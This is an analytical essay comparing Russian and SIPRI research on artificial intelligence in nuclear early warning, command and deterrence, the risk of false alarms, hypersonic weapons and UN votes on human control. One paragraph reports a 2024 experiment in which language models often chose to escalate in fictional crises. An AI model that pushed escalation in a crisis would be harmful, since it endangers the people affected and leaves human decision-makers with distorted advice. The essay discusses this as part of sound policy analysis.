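The ballistic missile, at seven kilometres a second, would take almost nine minutes to cover its 3,700 kilometres. The glider, at five kilometres a second, would cover its 800 kilometres in less than three minutes. It can also turn in flight, so the defender may not know until late whether it is heading for a city, an air base or a command post.

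Satellites reduce this disadvantage because they can detect the heat of the rocket that launches a long-range glider. The government would still get its first warning early, but radar confirmation would come late. That delay is dangerous in a false alarm. In 1983 Petrov doubted his satellite warning partly because the radars detected nothing. If gliders become common, an empty radar screen will not be reassuring until minutes before the supposed impact.

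They write that AI could help a command centre respond to a massive attack by weapons flying at different heights and speeds and from different directions. It could identify the weapons and help destroy them in the right order, recalculating as the situation changed. This is a task for air and missile defence, where a false alarm may waste interceptors. They do not discuss the president's decision on retaliation, where such an error could start a nuclear war.

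They also do not mention false data, although Stefanovich had warned about it in the monograph. Given such data, faster software would only produce the wrong result sooner, and late radar detection would make it harder to check the warning against another source.

The 2026 assessment questions whether people can properly check the recommendations of the Gospel, the AI system Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. The same doubt applies to officers who would use AI in early warning, but the assessment does not raise it there, even though it lists a better early-warning system first among the aims for AI in the nuclear and missile field.

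AI could also reduce the time a defender has to respond. The 2026 assessment mentions American work on putting AI into hypersonic weapons and predicts that on-board AI will help weapons such as Russia's Avangard glider get past defences. A glider that manoeuvres better leaves the defender less time to identify where it is heading.

Stefanovich wrote in 2025 that Russia led the world in deploying hypersonic weapons, which gives it a large part in the problem. He thought that its programme had so far been more stabilizing than destabilizing, and that non-nuclear hypersonic weapons could let a state delay nuclear use in a war. He also warned that wider competition in these weapons could destabilize relations between the great powers. The joint chapter's account of lost response time supports this warning more than it supports his favourable views.

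### Human control and the terms of a favourable verdict

Romashkina and Stefanovich reach a favourable conclusion, with conditions. If states introduce AI in a balanced and constructive way, it "might contribute to strengthening nuclear deterrence". It could also increase strategic stability if there is international oversight, or at least enough cooperation to understand more clearly how AI affects nuclear forces. Here they cite the American researcher Herbert Lin. In their closing paragraph, they say that an unambiguous assessment is impossible, particularly in the nuclear field, and warn against introducing military AI ad hoc, without a proper study of the consequences.

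Stronger deterrence does not always bring more stability. Software that helps Russian warheads get through American defences makes retaliation more certain, but it could also make an American president more anxious in a crisis. The condition about cooperation is also hard to meet, since the 2026 assessment describes official dialogue as slow and Moscow now calls its strategic stability talks with Washington closed. The assessment does not say what effect AI would have without that cooperation.

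They are unenthusiastic about the Biden administration's attempt to persuade other countries to accept that meaningful human control of AI is essential, above all in nuclear command. They write that the American initiatives did not "take into account all aspects" of AI's effect on the nuclear field, but do not name a neglected aspect. China has supported the general idea that humans should control decisions on nuclear use, though they note that it has not published a detailed position on AI and strategic stability.

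Writing alone in 2025, Stefanovich more bluntly accused Washington of trying to impose its own views. He called this "rather cynical" because the American military wanted AI in the nuclear sphere and was hiring private companies to introduce it. He named Anduril, a defence company whose Lattice software would process data from military satellites, including in early-warning systems.

The accusation is unconvincing because a government can use AI to process satellite data and still leave the launch decision to a person. Stefanovich's earlier warning about officers who rely entirely on a machine would have given the joint criticism a better objection. This neglected problem can arise even when a government promises human control.

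Russia's stated position is close to the American one. The 2026 assessment quotes the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, who said in December 2024 that replacing humans in decisions on nuclear use was "currently inappropriate". It adds that under Russia's principles of nuclear deterrence, the president decides on nuclear use. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that Russia consistently stresses the human role in military AI and the responsibility of individuals and the state for incidents.

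The word "currently" leaves Moscow free to change its position, and an interview with a general is not a commitment to other states. Still, both governments say that a person should decide. They seem to disagree less about that principle than about who sets the rules and how much the rules should cover.

Romashkina and Stefanovich list measures that other experts have proposed, such as formally giving up AI in certain weapons, improving emergency communications between nuclear powers, and agreeing on norms of responsible behaviour. They themselves prefer a multilateral dialogue in which states would exchange best practices for introducing AI and other new technologies into strategic weapons, explain how they see the consequences, and agree on common terms. Romashkina and Stefanovich give scientists and other experts a special role because official talks are slow.

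Stefanovich had already suggested a shared glossary for unofficial talks, modelled on a United Nations institute's lexicon for space security, though he admitted that it "could become a problem in itself". He also proposed that governments state unilaterally what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. They could do this even while the official dialogue is closed.

Exchanging best practices would need limits. Each side would benefit from learning how the other tests its early-warning software for false alarms, because it could suffer from the other's mistake. But no military will explain how it uses AI to plan patrol routes for its launchers, since an enemy could use the explanation to find them.

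## Comparison with SIPRI and other Western studies

In 2019, when Romashkina gave AI and nuclear risk a single paragraph, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a volume on Euro-Atlantic views of the subject, edited by Vincent Boulanin. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) drew on workshops the institute held in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. It warned that competition in military AI and premature adoption of AI in nuclear forces could make nuclear use more likely, according to SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*.

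The Russian and Swedish studies are connected. The IMEMO monograph cites the 2019 SIPRI volume. Stefanovich wrote a chapter for a later volume in the same series, edited by the Russian specialist Petr Topychkanov, who had written about Russian nuclear forces in the 2019 volume. Agreement between the two institutes is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

SIPRI returned to the subject in 2025. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) examines AI outside nuclear weapon systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares what governments and experts in different countries fear and what they might agree on.

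Both works define strategic stability more narrowly than Romashkina does. For Chernavskikh and Palayer, it means that nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first, and Su and colleagues also require that they have no incentive to build up their arsenals. But they cover all nine nuclear-armed states. Romashkina defines stability as a property of the whole system of military powers, yet her chapter with Stefanovich mostly considers AI's effect on large forces like Russia's.

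### Decision time

Romashkina and Stefanovich blame hypersonic weapons for the loss of decision time and hope AI can restore some of it. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI itself may reduce decision time, even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. In a conventional war, AI software lets one side find targets and strike sooner, so the other side has to respond sooner too. The fighting may then escalate until leaders consider using nuclear weapons before anyone has checked what is happening.

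They give no case in which this has happened. The nearest example is in the report by Su and colleagues. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, at targets in Pakistan, including an air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

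The missile's speed and the short warning explain that deadline, not AI, which supports Romashkina and Stefanovich. A BrahMos flies at about a kilometre a second, so it covers 30 to 45 kilometres in the time the adviser mentioned. However, Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response. If it does, fast weapons will have created the pressure to act quickly, and AI could make it easier to act without checking.

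The danger also depends on how ready a country's missiles are to launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry most about states that can launch within minutes of a warning, such as Russia and the United States. France has no policy of launching on warning, and China and India usually store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, so these states would have more time to discover that a belief was mistaken. Stefanovich defended high readiness for Moscow and Washington and did not propose reducing it.

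Su and colleagues hope that shared concern about launching on AI-generated warnings could give governments something to negotiate about. Their evidence isn't encouraging, since they find that states are holding on to launch-on-warning policies more firmly. The United States claims that China may be adopting such a policy too.

SIPRI's researchers see possible benefits in AI as well as a threat to decision time. Su and colleagues accept that software could detect an attack sooner and so give leaders longer to respond, which is close to the hope Romashkina and Stefanovich express. Su and colleagues also describe American work that uses AI to keep stored warheads safe and reliable and to detect illicit nuclear activity.

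### Early warning and machine advice

SIPRI's work on machine advice is closer to Stefanovich's early warnings than to the chapter he wrote with Romashkina. Stefanovich feared that officers would come to rely on what a system proposes. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide such systems into those that only organize and display data, those that predict events, and those that recommend actions. They think even a display can push a leader towards escalation, because people draw conclusions from how it presents the facts.

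Software is particularly weak at inferring what a government intends. It is much better at calculating where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile's path follows physical laws. In the invented false alarm described earlier, the software could forecast the damage from forty missiles but had no good way to judge whether the other side had any reason to launch them, the kind of question that made Petrov doubt his satellites.

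More training data would not easily solve this. Su and colleagues report a common concern that history offers too few nuclear crises to train a system on. Developers can simulate more, but these will reflect the developers' own ideas of how a nuclear war would begin.

Rarity also affects how officers should treat an alarm. Suppose a system checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports one in a millionth of its checks. At about 526,000 checks a year, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every such alarm so far would have been false, however accurate the system looked in tests. The operators could make the system less sensitive, but then it might miss a real attack. Su and colleagues note that governments also fear missing an attack, and that this fear may lead them to adopt more AI.

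In his early works, Stefanovich cited no incident to show that officers defer to machines. Chernavskikh and Palayer point to a study of the Patriot, a highly automated American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. This is better evidence for the nuclear case than Lavender, the Israeli targeting software that Stefanovich named later. The Patriot crews trusted the machine when they thought they were under attack and had very little time, not while approving a long list of targets out of routine.

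Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite weaker evidence, a 2024 experiment in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, often chose to escalate in fictional crises. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the experiment, and software that combines radar and satellite data need not use a language model. The result is a reason to keep language models out of recommendations on nuclear use, but it has little bearing on the accuracy of early warning.

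The June paper's practical advice is to train operators to question the machine's output and to let them compare information from several separate systems. This would help against a false-data attack as well as an accidental error.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear forces

Romashkina and Stefanovich discuss autonomous weapons mainly through battlefield examples and turn to nuclear forces separately. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect the two by asking what happens when more autonomous conventional weapons can find and destroy nuclear ones. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might use them early in a crisis. The attacker might also take more risks if its commanders believed the software made success likely.

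A country can also threaten nuclear forces without meaning to, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attack on one of these satellites or launchers might be part of a conventional campaign, but the other side could reasonably see it as preparation for a disarming strike.

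The two institutes describe Ukraine's drone attacks differently. Romashkina and Stefanovich say the drones that hit Russian bombers in June 2025 were remotely controlled, while Su and colleagues describe AI-guided drones with better target recognition and navigation. Both may be partly right, since a pilot can steer a drone until jamming cuts the link and software takes over.

SIPRI's researchers also note that Ukraine has struck Russian early-warning radars. Losing a radar raises the risk of a false alarm more than losing a bomber does, because officers use radar to check satellite warnings. Romashkina raised a similar concern in 2019 about attacks on early-warning satellites. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer read this as a response to Ukraine's drones.

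The June paper predicts that key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will survive in the near term despite advances in AI, because an attacker would still need enough weapons to hit submarines, silo fields and many airbases. It says smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

A small arsenal is much easier to destroy completely than a large one. In the earlier example, the attacker had about a 0.6 percent chance of destroying all of a hundred launchers. With the same odds against each launcher, the chance of destroying all of ten is about 60 percent. An improvement in tracking that hardly affects Russia could therefore give a small nuclear power good reason to fear a first strike. Under Romashkina's own definition, a war that began this way would be as much a failure of stability as one between Russia and the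 United States.

Governments may react to the fear before the capability exists. Su and colleagues give examples from several countries:

- A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors threatened American missile submarines, and made the case for mobile land-based missiles.
- Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers.
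- A committee of the British House of Lords acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary's first use of nuclear weapons more likely.

These documents show worry, but none shows that anyone can yet track a whole fleet of submarines or launchers. A worried government may still build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning, and its rivals will have to deal with the result even if the worry was unjustified. Stefanovich made the same point in 2025 about the perceived scale of a threat.

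Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who also wrote for SIPRI's 2019 volume, argued in his 2026 study that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but this has not given its officials that confidence, because they have long feared that American missile defences could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. Russia's Perimetr system and its development of Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone, therefore do not contradict his argument.

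His argument would strengthen the case that Romashkina and Stefanovich make for using AI as protection. If software that plans patrol routes made Moscow surer that its launchers would survive, Moscow would have less reason to automate retaliation or to launch on an uncertain warning. The same reasoning applies to American forces, so each country has an interest in the other being confident that its forces would survive. The argument also counts against reconnaissance AI, which makes its owner safer only by making a rival less sure of its own forces' survival.

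### Russian and Western experts

The disagreements described so far only partly follow nationality. SIPRI published Stefanovich's warning about machine advice in its series, and American and British authors share the Russian fear for second-strike forces. Su and colleagues report a broad consensus among Russian experts that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. They rely partly on Oleg Shakirov's 2023 survey of Russian writing, which he produced for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. Romashkina and Stefanovich are therefore in the Russian mainstream when they support human control.

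Nationality has more influence on the examples the researchers choose. Romashkina and Stefanovich examine Israeli targeting software and American diplomacy critically, and say little about the risks of Russian systems. SIPRI's researchers repeatedly name Poseidon as a danger, but they also discuss American, Chinese and Indian programmes. Stefanovich criticized underwater nuclear drones in the monograph, so a Russian author can make such criticisms, but the joint chapter is less critical than some of his earlier work.

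### Remedies

Su and colleagues propose a dialogue much like the one Romashkina and Stefanovich want, and are equally doubtful about a new treaty or special forum while relations are so poor. They would use existing meetings and begin by asking nuclear powers which features of AI systems they consider destabilizing.

They go further on specific measures. One is a hotline for incidents involving AI, modelled on the link that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Another is a code of conduct based on the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Stefanovich also wanted to extend incident agreements to underwater drones, so the two institutes could start from a common proposal here.

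Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think this is achievable because no such system is believed to be in service yet. The ban would have to cover every platform able to carry a nuclear weapon; otherwise governments could keep a system by calling it conventional. Romashkina and Stefanovich mention giving up AI in certain weapons only as other experts' idea. The ban could affect Russia directly by stopping Poseidon from operating as intended.

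Verification would be difficult. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that chooses its own route may look exactly like one that needs orders, and a software update could turn one into the other. Romashkina accepted in 2022 that verifying a promise not to attack command systems might seem impossible, and a promise about autonomous drones would be no easier to verify.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends older measures that avoid some of this difficulty, including military contacts, lower readiness of nuclear forces, and notice of missile launches and major exercises. Notice of a launch gives an early-warning officer information to check against the machine's report, whatever software either side uses. Lower readiness would directly reduce the danger of a false alarm, but Stefanovich, who defends high readiness, would find it the hardest of these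 measures to accept. The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but governments would argue about what counts as reckless.

### Official positions and votes

American policy on human control has been more explicit than Russian policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means that the promise also covers the warning and advice that lead up to the decision. France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment that year, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision in November 2024.

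Su and colleagues list Russia among the states that have not yet taken a clear official position on AI in the nuclear field, but they quote Karakaev, the missile forces commander whose remarks the 2026 chapter also uses. His reasons were that the technology had not been "fully studied and worked out", which may change, and that weapons of such "colossal power" need constant human attention, which better software would not change. In the separate UN debate on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected the idea of "meaningful" human control and any discussion of degrees of human involvement.

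On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI, and Russia and the United States voted against all of them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports these votes. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) cover the earlier American votes.

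| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | American vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | No such resolution |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | For |

The nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also opposed it. No nuclear weapon state supported it, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), so China must have abstained.

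These votes do not prove that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already promised human control, and both co-sponsored the general resolution on military AI. The obstacle may have been the wording of the nuclear resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and demands human control "pending" that elimination.

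Some officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that praising human control over these weapons would make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. Their objections led the United States to drop a sentence on such control from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Wording that satisfies these states is therefore likely to annoy the nuclear powers, even when everyone agrees that a person should decide.

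The United States objected to the general resolution on broader grounds. Klare quotes its delegation's warning against the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" for AI. Bruun and colleagues partly attribute the similar American reversal on autonomous weapons to the change of administration. Romashkina and Stefanovich had complained that Biden's initiatives were incomplete, but a year after he left office the United States and Russia were voting together against other countries' initiatives.

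Russia voted against the general resolution, which set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members and to academics, industry and civil society. That vote is awkward for Romashkina and Stefanovich's own proposal. They would have liked the talks to focus on strategic weapons, which they did not, but the talks were still a multilateral dialogue in which experts could take part.

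Russia does support some UN work on AI. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The draft leaves out military uses, so it does not cover AI in nuclear forces. This exclusion is common at the UN, where the new scientific panel on AI also has a purely civilian mandate.
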